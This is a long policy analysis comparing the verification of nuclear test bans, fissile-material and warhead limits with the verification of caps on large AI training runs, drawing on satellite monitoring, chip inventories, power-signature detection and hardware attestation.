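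The 1963 treaty permits an underground test only if no radioactive debris falls outside the testing state's borders. Neighbouring countries could check this with air filters on their own soil.

### Three inspections or seven

By early 1963 the Soviet Union had offered two or three inspections a year to examine suspicious tremors on its territory, and the United States wanted seven. The difference was small, but it reflected a disagreement about how much doubt each government could tolerate, and it blocked a comprehensive ban.

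The amount of doubt depended on how many earthquakes could be mistaken for tests. *Seismic Source Size and Yield for Nuclear Explosions* explains that negotiators had needed to estimate this number since the talks began in 1958, which required a formula linking magnitude to yield. Their first formula relied on chemical explosions and a single underground nuclear test. Earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude. By the Semipalatinsk formula, a 1-kiloton test is 0.75 of a unit smaller in magnitude than a 10-kiloton test, so watching for the smaller test brings in about 5.6 times as many earthquakes.

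Instruments could rule out many of these tremors, and inspectors could visit some of the rest. Suppose, using invented numbers, that either 70 or 20 tremors a year remain unexplained, including any hidden tests. Suppose also that inspectors choose which ones to visit at random and always recognise a test site.

| Unexplained tremors | Inspections | Chance of visiting the site of a single hidden test | Chance of visiting at least one site if there are five |
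|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 3 | 4% | 20% |
| 70 | 7 | 10% | 42% |
| 20 | 3 | 15% | 60% |
| 20 | 7 | 35% | 92% |

Seven inspections look inadequate if a single hidden test would be a disaster, but three might be enough if only a long series of tests would matter and getting caught once would have severe consequences. The table also shows that better instruments could have done more than extra inspections, by leaving fewer tremors unexplained. Three visits among 20 unexplained tremors are more likely to uncover a series of tests than seven visits among 70.

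Real inspectors would have gone to the most suspicious places first, which would have improved their odds of finding a test. But seismometers could not pinpoint a small tremor, so inspectors might have had to search a large area for a sealed tunnel. Both governments could accept these estimates and still want different numbers of inspections. Too few would have exposed Washington to Soviet cheating. Moscow feared that inspectors would discover how greatly it had exaggerated its stock of deliverable nuclear weapons, according to the JFK Library. The treaty left out underground tests, so the two governments did not have to agree on a number.

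### The Vela flash of 1979

Even a test in the atmosphere can remain in dispute. On 22 September 1979 an ageing American Vela satellite recorded a double flash over the far south of the Atlantic or Indian Ocean, but could locate it only to within a region thousands of kilometres across. If it was a nuclear explosion, its yield was probably a few kilotons.

The White House asked a panel of scientists led by Jack Ruina, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to review the evidence. In 1980 the panel concluded that the flash was probably not a nuclear explosion, because the satellite's two light sensors had disagreed about the brightness of the second flash in a way they had not during known nuclear tests. The panel suggested that a tiny meteoroid had struck the satellite and knocked off fragments that glinted in the sun near the sensors.

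Many scientists at the weapons laboratories and in the intelligence agencies disagreed. Vela satellites had recorded dozens of double flashes before, and all had come from nuclear tests. Navy researchers found underwater sounds that fitted an explosion. Later work drew attention to traces of radioactive iodine in the thyroids of Australian sheep. But aircraft searched for debris, which could have settled the question, and found none.

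Most of those who believe it was a test suspect Israel, perhaps with South African help. President Jimmy Carter wrote in his diary in February 1980 that American scientists increasingly believed this. Israel has never confirmed it. The evidence for a nuclear explosion is strong but not conclusive. The evidence that Israel was responsible is weaker because it depends mainly on who had the means and motive.

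### Lop Nur, June 2020

The American allegation that China conducted a nuclear test at Lop Nur on 22 June 2020 raises the opposite problem. The signal was so faint that its cause is uncertain, but if it was a nuclear explosion, nobody doubts that China was responsible.

Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that a station in Kazakhstan, 720 kilometres away, had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75 in 2020. Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) quotes him as seeing "very little possibility" that it was anything but "a singular explosion". China's tests of 1990 to 1996 had magnitudes between 4.9 and 6.5, according to the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026). The 2020 event's waves were therefore about 140 times smaller than those of the weakest of these tests.

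A magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to about 5 tons of TNT under the Semipalatinsk formula and about 36 tons under the Nevada formula. The State Department's estimate was 10 tons, according to SWP. All these figures are rough because seismologists derived the formulas from much larger explosions.

The CTBTO first said that its network had detected nothing that day consistent with a nuclear test. On 17 February 2026 Floyd said that the network had recorded two small events, 12 seconds apart, at 9:18 Greenwich time, and that the data alone could not establish their cause. The statements are compatible because the first was about identifying a nuclear test and the second was about detecting an event.

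The best evidence for an explosion is the P/S ratio. The Norwegian seismologists Liang cites found strong P waves relative to the S waves, as an explosion would produce. But they had a good recording from only one station, and they cautioned that an earthquake can look similar with so little data.

SWP goes further, calling both events explosions and suggesting that the second signal came from an underground cavity collapsing after the blast. A collapse would have to happen where the explosion did, yet the CTBTO's two estimated locations are nearly 60 kilometres apart. Estimates for such faint events can easily be wrong by tens of kilometres, so the distance does not rule out a collapse, but it does not support the idea either.

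SWP's argument from yield is weaker still. A state can muffle an underground test to make it look smaller, and SWP calculates that if China did so, the true yield was 200 to 400 tons. It then treats this yield as strong evidence of a nuclear explosion, since permitted experiments are much smaller. This reasoning is circular, because SWP gets the high yield by assuming that China muffled a test.

Small tremors are also common in the wider region. Kitov did not know the exact time of the alleged test, so he searched the network's recordings for all of 21 to 23 June, over an area about 750 kilometres across. His software found 30 probable events, 12 of them on 22 June, while the network's official list has only one for all three days. Twenty of the 30 fell between 6:00 and 15:00, which suggested to him that most came from mining and other industry. The disputed signal also came within those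 hours. Many other events in the region could therefore produce a faint signal, but this does not make the disputed one a mining blast, since few of the 30 events may have been near the test site.

Other public evidence has not settled the matter. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no sign of a test on that date. Images from 2020 to 2024 do show new roads, tunnels and storage for explosives at Lop Nur, but SWP notes similar construction at the American and Russian sites. The United States may know more than it has published. Yeaw declined to say whether it had intelligence beyond the seismic data, according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). The State Department complained in a 2020 report that China had blocked the CTBTO's access to data from seismic stations on Chinese territory, according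 to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*.

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty would allow inspectors to visit the site of a suspicious event, but only once the treaty is in force. Kimball, of the Arms Control Association, wants the nuclear powers to agree on voluntary measures at their test sites in the meantime. SWP reports that the Biden administration invited observers from the other four original nuclear powers to the Nevada site, but China and Russia declined.

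## Why stockpiles, fissile material and research were harder to limit

The dispute over Lop Nur is about what happened at a known place in a known minute. If the United States instead accused China of hiding plutonium, it would have to work out how much China had produced since the 1960s and where all of it was now, and seismometers and air filters would be of little help.

### Events, stocks and activities

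A nuclear test is a brief event, and some of its energy leaves the site. Warheads and plutonium are stocks that sit in storage, and distant instruments can detect almost nothing from them. Research and the production of fissile material are activities that go on for months or years, and they are only as visible as the equipment they need.

| Limit on | What an outsider must find out |
|---|---|
| Tests | Whether an explosion has happened since the ban began |
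| Warheads or plutonium | How much exists in the whole country, including what it made before the treaty |
| Production of fissile material | Whether any plant is producing for weapons, including plants the government has not declared |
| Weapons research | What scientists are working on, and for what purpose |

A limit on a stockpile covers everything a country has already made, so an outsider has to reconstruct decades of production to verify it. A test ban requires no such history, because it allows no explosions from the day it starts. Finding no violations is also weaker evidence of compliance with a stockpile limit. If a good seismic network records no explosion for a year, there was probably no test large enough for it to detect, but inspectors who find no hidden warheads in that time may not know where to look.

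### From the Baruch Plan to May 1955

The first American plan for controlling nuclear weapons covered stockpiles and production while both were still small. In January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission. According to EBSCO, the American government asked a group that included Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, the head of a public power company, to study the problem. The group's consultants set out their advice in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946).

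The consultants had begun by looking for a workable system of inspection, but they wrote in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that the facts "preclude any reasonable reliance upon inspection" as the main safeguard while countries ran their own nuclear industries. A reactor that generates power also makes plutonium, so rival governments could lawfully go most of the way to a bomb. The consultants proposed that an international authority should own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium and run the dangerous plants itself. Inspectors could then treat any uranium mine in national hands as a violation, whatever the uranium was for.

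The financier Bernard Baruch altered the proposal and presented it to the commission in June 1946. His version, the Baruch Plan, added penalties that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Under the plan, the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet draft convention of 19 June, reprinted in *The USSR Proposes Disarmament* (Progress Publishers, 1986), would have banned the weapons first. The Soviet Union proposed its own controls a year later. In 1954 its negotiators were still attacking the Western control plan as an attempt to monopolise nuclear secrets and gather information on the Soviet Union, according to *Security Council*, a journal's summary of the talks.

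While the American and Soviet governments argued, weapons and fissile material became harder to account for. In mid-1946 the United States had fewer than ten bombs and the Soviet Union had none, so inspectors could still have traced nearly all of it. By the end of 1955 the American stockpile had passed 2,000 warheads.

Western governments had insisted for years that a country could hide nuclear weapons from inspectors, and on 10 May 1955 the Soviet Union conceded this. Its new disarmament proposals acknowledged "possibilities beyond the reach of international control" for making atomic and hydrogen bombs in secret (Clemens and Griffiths, *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament*, 1965). The next day the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, said, "It is possible to have controllers, but not to exert control."

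The concession suited Moscow because if inspectors could not find hidden bombs, there was less reason to let them into Soviet factories. The proposals still called for complete nuclear disarmament, even though Moscow's own argument implied that nobody could verify it. American officials were privately reaching a similar conclusion. On 26 May Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's adviser on disarmament, told the National Security Council that the United States should stop proposing to eliminate nuclear weapons, and he raised the possibility of controlling the means of delivering them instead. Eisenhower agreed that a ban had little chance of removing the danger, and he wanted controls on aircraft, submarines and missiles, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 250th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955). Stassen added that the United States would not be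 particularly worried if the Soviet Union smuggled a few bombs to China, because the United States would keep its own large arsenal.

The Soviet package of 10 May included a test ban supervised by an international commission. Clemens and Griffiths report that during 1955 and 1956 the Soviet government came to hold that a test ban needed no special inspection machinery, while it also held that inspectors could not find hidden bombs. Soviet dislike of inspection partly explains both positions, but both claims were also largely true at the time, when most tests took place in the atmosphere.

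Western governments did not take up the Soviet offer. The French delegate, Jules Moch, had said it looked "too good to be true", since it accepted much of what the West had asked for. In September Stassen placed a "reservation" on every disarmament position the United States had taken before that summer, and Western delegates called for more research into the problems of control that Moscow had described. Hidden stocks were a sound reason to hesitate, and also a convenient one for governments that relied on nuclear weapons to offset the larger Soviet army.

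### Counting plutonium

Even the owner of a stock may not know its exact size. In 1996 the US Department of Energy published a history of American plutonium from 1944 to 1994. The department's records implied about 2.8 tonnes more plutonium than it could physically account for, a gap that specialists call an inventory difference.

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants, assumes that a first bomb needs about 8 kilograms of plutonium, including what is lost in manufacturing. On that basis the gap is worth

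2,800 kg ÷ 8 kg = 350 weapons.

A skilled designer needs less. At 4 kilograms each, which the American government has acknowledged can be enough, the figure is 700.

The gap could have arisen without theft. Some plutonium sticks to pipes and equipment, some leaves in waste that workers measured badly, and early estimates of how much the reactors had made were rough. The gap is only 2.5 per cent of the roughly 111 tonnes that the United States had produced or acquired, but the government was auditing its own plants, with full access to its records and staff. A foreign inspector would have had less information and would have had to consider the possibility that the records were false.

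The significance of 350 weapons depends on how many each side is allowed to keep. They would have been about 1 per cent of the American stockpile in 1967, when it exceeded 31,000 warheads, but would be 23 per cent of the 1,550 deployed warheads that New START allowed. If every country had promised to disarm completely, a government that had hidden 350 warheads would have the world's only nuclear arsenal. Stassen could be relaxed about a few smuggled bombs because he was not proposing to disarm.

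Countries can get around this problem by agreeing on what each will give up, without knowing each other's totals. U.S. State Department records show that later in the 1950s, American negotiators told the Soviet side they could not judge a 15 per cent cut in armaments without knowing the starting figure. They suggested that each side list specific quantities of identified weapons instead. Russia and the United States did something similar in 1993, when Russia agreed to dilute 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from weapons and sell it as reactor fuel. American monitors could check what Russia diluted without knowing how much it kept. Such deals can reduce a stockpile without limiting how much remains.

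A limit on AI chips would face the same difficulty with chips sold before it began. Baker writes that both nuclear and AI treaties may have to verify nationwide inventories of dual-use items.

### A cutoff for fissile material

A ban on producing new fissile material avoids part of the accounting problem because it does not cover existing stocks. Eisenhower proposed one in March 1956, suggesting that future production should no longer add to any country's weapons.

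Production is also easier to detect than a finished stock. Reactors give off heat, and radioactive krypton gas escapes when a plant dissolves spent fuel to extract plutonium. Enriching uranium once took enormous buildings and the output of several power stations, but modern centrifuge plants are much smaller and can run underground. Baker finds that the agency's original inspection system, which focused on sites that governments declared, repeatedly missed secret ones. Those secret programmes were abandoned or discovered before they produced weapons, but Iraq came close enough by 1991 to prompt much stronger rules.

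Verification was one of several obstacles to a cutoff in fissile material production. The National Security Archive's *We can't go on the way we are* links the cutoff's failure in the 1960s to its use in propaganda campaigns. Leaders on both sides made disarmament proposals to calm public fears but never let diplomacy override their military plans. The United States also had far more material, so a cutoff would have preserved its lead. In April 1964, when both governments had production to spare, they announced parallel cuts in planned production without a treaty or inspections.

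By then Washington had long since separated testing from production. According to documents in an archive run by the advocacy group ICAAD, Stassen proposed a test suspension beginning in September 1958 and left the production cutoff for later negotiations.

The idea revived after the Cold War. In March 1995 Gerald Shannon, a Canadian diplomat, persuaded the Conference on Disarmament, the main forum for multilateral arms talks, to accept a mandate to negotiate a treaty banning the production of fissile material for weapons. The treaty was to be "non-discriminatory, multilateral and internationally and effectively verifiable". Governments disagreed about whether it should also cover material they already had, so Shannon left every delegation free to raise existing stocks once the talks began.

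The disagreement has blocked the talks ever since. Pakistan argues that a ban on future production alone would lock in India's larger supply of material. It also objects to the exemption from nuclear trade rules that India won in 2008, which lets India import fuel for its power reactors and save its own uranium for weapons. India and most of the original nuclear powers want the ban to leave out existing stocks. The conference works by consensus, so Pakistan can block the talks alone. In 2010 the National Security Archive described Pakistan as seeking time to build up its stockpile and catch up with India.

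Doubts about verification do not explain this deadlock well. The George W. Bush administration argued in 2004 that nobody could verify such a treaty effectively, but Barack Obama dropped the objection in 2009 and the talks still did not start. But including existing stocks, as Pakistan demands, would bring back the accounting problem. In 2026, thirty-one years after Shannon's mandate, there is still no treaty. The United States, Russia, Britain and France each say they no longer make fissile material for weapons, but they stopped only after building up large stocks.

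### Launchers and warheads

The negotiators of SALT I limited launchers because the United States could use satellites to count missile silos but not warheads. A silo is a deep concrete shaft that takes many months to dig and cannot be moved, while a warhead for a long-range missile is roughly the size of a person and can travel in an ordinary lorry.

The freeze on launchers did not stop either side from putting more warheads on each missile. From 1970 the United States deployed missiles that each carried three warheads, and the Soviet Union later followed with similar weapons. The number of warheads rose steeply during the 1970s.

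Neither side could see how many warheads the other's missiles carried. The SALT II negotiators partly solved this problem by relying on missile flight tests, which each side could follow with radar. Once a country had tested a type of missile with several warheads, the treaty counted every missile of that type as carrying several.

Later treaties let inspectors look more closely. Under New START, they could choose a deployed missile and count the objects on its front end, which the host country had covered. They did not confirm that the objects were nuclear warheads, and the treaty did not limit warheads in storage. In 1992, when the Senate was considering START I, Senator Joseph Biden proposed a condition requiring the president to seek an arrangement with Russia to monitor the number of stockpiled warheads. The International Panel on Fissile Materials has the text. No treaty has yet included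 such an arrangement.

To verify a limit on stored warheads, inspectors would have to tell a real warhead from a dummy inside a closed container. Plutonium and uranium emit gamma rays at characteristic energies, and plutonium also emits neutrons. A detailed measurement of this radiation could show that the object was a weapon, but it could also reveal how much material it contained and how the parts fit together. Coe and Vaynman quote American officials warning in 1964 that inspections of re-entry vehicles, the shells that protect warheads as they fall through the atmosphere, might disclose sensitive information about the warheads.

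Engineers have tried to solve this with an information barrier, a sealed instrument that takes the full measurement but displays only a pass or a fail. The owner of the warhead must be sure that the instrument does not store the data, and the inspector must be sure that the owner has not rigged it to pass fake warheads. Each side therefore has reason to distrust an instrument supplied by the other.

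Checking missiles under the INF Treaty was easier than authenticating warheads. Inspectors at a Soviet missile factory used an X-ray scanner to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25. The two missiles had the same first stage but second stages of different sizes, so inspectors needed only a rough measurement of one part. Even then, Coe and Vaynman report, Soviet officials complained that the images covered several centimetres more than the treaty allowed. A similarly rough measurement would not authenticate a warhead, because its owner wants to hide most of the details that distinguish it from a good dummy.

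### Research

Weapons designers need offices, computers and workshops, as many other scientists do. Unlike a nuclear test, their calculations release no gas and do not shake the ground. From outside, a building where physicists design warheads looks like one where they study stars or reactor safety.

Secrecy can itself suggest that research is under way. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb. He was right, but he could not tell from the missing papers how far they had got. Soviet spies found out much more. Spies are a poor basis for a treaty, though, because a government may be unable to prove a violation without exposing its source.

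Laboratory inspectors would have to read notebooks and question staff to learn the purpose of the work, which makes the trade-off between transparency and security unusually severe. The CIA's 1951 study of disarmament, which Coe and Vaynman describe, found that the Soviet Union would "gain heavily" from detailed inspections of atomic research because it then knew little about American work.

The Biological Weapons Convention shows how strong this reluctance can be. It bans the development and production of biological weapons but does not expressly ban research. By the early 1990s Western governments knew about the enormous Soviet programme. The United States still turned down the chance to strengthen inspections, mainly to protect its own biodefence research, according to a history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas that Coe and Vaynman cite.

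A test ban indirectly restricts weapons research by denying designers the evidence they would get from nuclear tests, and it doesn't require laboratory inspections. Simulation can replace some of that evidence.

### Missile limits as a counterexample

The missile treaties of 1972, 1987 and 1991 were able to limit a stock partly because missile launchers are large and slow to build, and silos cannot be moved. Plutonium and warheads are harder to limit because they are small and portable, and because old production is easy to hide.

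Satellites made a limit on launchers possible to verify, but they don't explain why the superpowers agreed to one in 1972. American satellites had photographed Soviet missile sites since 1960, and in 1961 the CIA used the pictures to sharply cut its estimate of Soviet missile strength. So the basic ability to count launchers existed before the proposed missile freeze failed in 1964. Coe and Vaynman can reply that the freeze would have covered the missiles themselves, which satellites could not count, and that satellites improved greatly afterwards. But Moscow would have had little reason to accept even a freeze on launchers in 1964, when the United States had several times as many intercontinental missiles. By 1972 the Soviet Union had about 1,600 land-based launchers, including those under construction, against 1,054 American ones, which made a limit acceptable to Moscow.

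The technical and political explanations are harder to separate for the INF Treaty of 1987. In late 1983 the Pentagon asked Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, for ways to monitor factory gates, and by 1986 Sandia was working on specific designs. In September 1986, at a conference in Stockholm, the Soviet Union agreed to allow foreign inspections of military exercises on its territory. No new sensor had made those inspections safer, so a political change must explain much of the decision. But political will was not enough to settle the treaty. Coe and Vaynman report that arguments over inspections delayed it after the two sides had agreed on which missiles to eliminate.

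START I extended inspections to long-range missiles in 1991, when the two governments had already been inspecting each other for three years under the INF Treaty. Baker finds that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones, which suggests that the earlier treaty helped. But Gorbachev was also still in power and badly needed better relations with the West, so here too it is unclear whether the earlier inspections or his political needs explain the agreement.

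None of these treaties limited weapons research or fissile material. Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, but each could first remove the nuclear devices from the warheads and keep them.

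## What a large AI training run reveals to outsiders

A large AI training run lasts weeks or months, as plutonium production does, and outsiders can detect it mainly through the equipment it needs. Nothing like a shock wave or a radioactive gas leaves the site when a run begins. Observers abroad see buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, and must infer what the chips inside are doing.

| | Nuclear test | Large training run |
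|---|---|---|
| Range | Seismic stations can detect it thousands of kilometres away | Satellites can see the site, but confirming a run takes access or spies |
| Duration | The explosion takes less than a second | Weeks or months, in a building that stands for years |
| Ambiguity | A small test can look like an earthquake or a mining blast | The same chips can train a model, serve users or do science |
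| Attribution | Usually clear on land, sometimes unclear at sea | The host country is clear, but the company using the chips may not be |
| Time to detection | Hours for seismic waves, days or weeks for xenon | Construction gives months of warning, but outsiders may never notice the run itself |

Training runs compare well with nuclear tests only in how much warning they give. The largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. That is fast for construction on this scale, but still gives a rival time to notice a site before training starts there.

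### Buildings, power and chip sales

Epoch AI, a research organisation, tracks the industry through satellite images and public records. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts a site at New Carlisle, Indiana, first. The site, a project of Amazon and the AI developer Anthropic, had about 1,037 megawatts (MW) of capacity for computing hardware in November. Colossus 2, which belongs to SpaceXAI, had 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. Roughly four in five of these estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. New Carlisle's capacity could plausibly be anywhere from 740 to 1,450 MW, so the order of the top three is uncertain.

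Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that analysts distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory by its combination of cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Cooling is the most informative because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. From seven cooling towers at a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, which almost exactly matched a permit. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, however, analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1,500 MW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

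Much of this evidence is available because American local governments publish building and air-quality permits and companies announce their plans. For a secret site in a less open country, analysts might have only the images. Epoch AI estimates that, even with permits and announcements to draw on, its database covered 45 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity on 6 November 2026, though the true share could be anywhere from 30 to 78 per cent. The database concentrates on large, recent sites, so most of the remaining capacity is probably not hidden.

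Outsiders can also use chip sales to work out who owns the hardware for a large training run. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the company that owned them. They expect that further work could trace much of the remainder and leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That would be 5 per cent of the total, but enough for ten training runs of 100,000 chips each. The American plutonium gap posed the same problem. Sales records also show who bought a chip, but not necessarily where it is now.

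### One visible run and one that is not

Suppose that a chip can perform 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's widely used H100. Suppose also that a training run gets 40 per cent of that speed on average, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another, and that each chip and its supporting equipment draw 1.4 kilowatts (kW). A run of 5×10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips then works out as follows:

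- Speed: 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4×10^19 FLOP per second
- Time: 5×10^26 ÷ 4×10^19 = 1.25×10^7 seconds, or about 145 days
- Power: 100,000 × 1.4 kW = 140 MW

A much smaller run of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 chips needs far less:

- Speed: 1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4×10^17 FLOP per second
- Time: 10^24 ÷ 4×10^17 = 2.5×10^6 seconds, or about 29 days
- Power: 1,000 × 1.4 kW = 1.4 MW

Satellites should be able to find the 140 MW site. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that they can reliably detect data centres down to about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100s. A data centre of that size could fit in 2,000 square metres, but it would need large cooling towers or chillers, which look odd on such a small building. A 1 MW data centre could use the same kind of air-cooled chiller as a hospital, hotel or supermarket. Electricity records would not help much either, because Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the world has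 between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres of 1 MW or more, and many other businesses draw as much power.

The 10 MW limit is rough and rests largely on one test of software that classifies satellite images. The software found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below it. Some larger sites could also be hard to recognise. According to Epoch AI, Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips without any obvious cooling fans outside, though Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power. Intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers because they have sharper images and human sources.

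A developer can also use fewer chips for longer. On the same assumptions, one chip performs about 1.26×10^22 FLOP in a year, which gives the smallest site that could reach each cap in that time:

| Training cap (FLOP) | Chips needed to reach it in a year | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 80 | 0.1 MW |
| 10^25 | 800 | 1.1 MW |
| 10^26 | 7,900 | 11 MW |
| 10^27 | 79,000 | 111 MW |

Satellites could therefore help to enforce a cap of about 10^26 or more, but not one much lower. Koopmanschap and Barten found four proposals with strict caps. Two set the cap at 10^27, which satellites could help to enforce, and the others set it at 10^24 and 10^25, which are too low. The lowest cap that satellites can help to enforce will rise as chips do more work per watt, but lawmakers may want to lower a cap if developers learn to build equally capable models with less computation.

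A low cap is also hard to verify at known sites. The 100,000 chips in the first example could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours. All of New Carlisle, if its chips matched these assumptions, could do it in less than an hour. A verifier (whoever checks compliance for the other parties) could therefore know exactly where such a site was and still miss the violation.

### Training, serving users or doing science

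From outside, a data centre that is training a model looks much like one that is answering users' questions or simulating the weather. Heat and power use show that the chips are busy. Epoch AI notes that developers may use the same data centres to experiment with models, train them and deploy them. It often does not know which company is renting the chips or how many chips that company is renting.

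A power meter at the site could help distinguish training from inference. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together at high power, then exchange their results at lower power, and this cycle repeats about once a second. Inference has no such steady rhythm because the mix of users' requests keeps changing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that follows the rhythm even when it drifts. In simulations, it detected at least 96 per cent of training runs from five minutes of readings taken twice a second, with false alarms in 1 per cent of cases. Operators could try to disguise a run, but with a full day of readings the software still caught at least 87 per cent of runs under the best disguise tested. That disguise also made small-scale training much more expensive.

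These results come from a mathematical model of a data centre, because the researchers had no power data from a real one. The software detects the rhythm rather than the training itself, so other work with a similar cycle sets it off. Some scientific simulations have such a cycle because they also alternate between calculating and exchanging data.

False alarms could become a problem even if the method works as well in practice. For day-long observations, the researchers set the rate at 0.1 per cent. Scher and Thiergart, who study AI verification, cite an estimate of about 500 data centres above 10 MW worldwide. If each had a meter and none was training, that rate would still give

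500 × 365 × 0.001 ≈ 180 false alarms a year.

In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree whether to allow three or seven nuclear test inspections a year. Inspectors of AI training would need a quicker way to resolve most alarms, such as checking the operator's own records.

### Methods that need the operator's help

Inspectors could begin with a chip inventory. Each data centre would declare the number and type of its chips, and inspectors would count them and install cameras to check that none were removed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that governments could start this immediately if they granted access. No international body keeps such an inventory in 2026. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, rates the feasibility of inventories as low for now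 because they require a central authority with the power to demand them. Krawec thinks researchers could more easily build a public database of open-source information, like the one nuclear inspectors use, because nobody would have to consent.

A chip could also help prove its location by answering signals from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick enough reply shows that the chip is close to the server. But each chip would have to protect the secret key that identifies it, even from a government with physical access to the chip. Scher and Thiergart expect this to require better chip security.

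Usage logs would record which job ran on which chips and for how long. A verifier would add up the hours and check whether enough were unaccounted for to allow a banned run. At the speeds assumed above, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours. A site with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so even if the logs accounted for 99 per cent of them, enough would be left for the run. A run of 5×10^26 FLOP takes about 350 million chip-hours, or nearly five months of the site's entire capacity, so a verifier should be able to rule it out even with mediocre logs.

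Cloud companies already keep records like these to bill their customers, but a rival government would have little reason to trust the records. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* suggests starting with self-reporting and with audit trails that cryptography makes hard to falsify. A rival government would still need other evidence to check that the logs are accurate.

The network that connects the chips could provide some of that evidence. During training, groups of chips must repeatedly send one another their proposed changes to the model's parameters. With a trillion parameters at two bytes each, that is about two terabytes at every step, while sending a user a page of text takes a few kilobytes. Inspectors could attach devices to the cables to compare the traffic with the declared work. They could also cap the traffic. Scher and Thiergart describe clusters of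 128 chips with fast connections inside each cluster and very slow ones to the outside, so the chips could serve users but not join a large training run efficiently. They think engineers could do this with small changes to existing equipment. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), devices that analyse the traffic need more work, and the strongest versions need redesigned hardware.

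Recomputing samples of a declared training run would test whether it happened as described. The operator saves the model's parameters at regular intervals, along with the code and data used in between. The verifier picks some intervals at random, repeats the calculation and checks that it ends with the same parameters. If 5 per cent of the intervals are false, a verifier who checks 60 has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false interval (1 − 0.95^60), however long the run was.

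Researchers can already repeat parts of their own runs, although small rounding differences between chips make the results harder to compare. Rival governments would also need a data centre that they all trusted not to leak the model or data, and none exists. Re-computation also cannot detect work that the operator left out of the logs, so Baker and colleagues would pair it with sensors such as power meters to check that the declared jobs account for all the computation at the site.

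With hardware attestation, a chip uses its secret key to sign a statement about the code it ran, and the verifier can check the signature without seeing the model or the data. Some leading AI chips already have a confidential computing feature that can do part of this. The UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that it is secure against every government. The verifier also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and nobody can fully inspect a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Warhead inspectors had a similar reason to distrust an information barrier that the other side had built.

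For now, the most practical methods are whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff, because they need no new technology and a large training run involves many engineers. Baker and colleagues count these methods among six largely independent layers of verification, but cannot say how well they would work, because that depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal those employees are.

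### How soon the methods could be ready

Baker was cautiously optimistic in the 2023 comparison with nuclear verification. Governments had accepted burdens and intrusions in the nuclear case that look at least as bad as those AI inspections would bring. Nearly all of them had disclosed the locations of their nuclear power facilities, and Washington and Moscow had shared the locations of nuclear weapon bases. But Baker's optimism depended on engineers developing secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing private data, and on governments setting up a limited inspection system early, with powers they could expand quickly after a crisis.

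The University of Oxford's AI governance programme came to a similar view two years later, in *Verification for International AI Governance*. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) found that governments could already verify some AI agreements, such as those to pool resources, but not rules on what data centres compute. They thought such rules would become verifiable with five years of serious effort, even if developers could spread training across many small sites. They were much less hopeful about AI in weapons. They also found that satellites and spying were of limited use for checking computation, because these seldom give reliable, continuous detail about what runs inside a rival's data centres.

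Harack and colleagues estimate that new verification features built into AI chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's computing power, whereas devices attached outside the chips might take as little as several months of focused work. The UN Scientific Advisory Board consulted other experts, whose views on hardware-based verification ranged from achievable in two years for tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

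The focused work has hardly begun. In October 2026, Kimpson and colleagues were still testing a power meter, one of the simplest devices on the list, on simulated data, whereas seismologists had recorded some real underground explosions by 1963.

### Monitoring within states and between them

In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), the nuclear policy specialists Ankit Panda and James McKeon warn that AI researchers often confuse two kinds of nuclear verification: monitoring within a state and monitoring between states. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors within a state when it checks that a country has not diverted material from civilian nuclear power to weapons. Arms control treaties require monitoring between states, in which governments check whether their rivals are complying.

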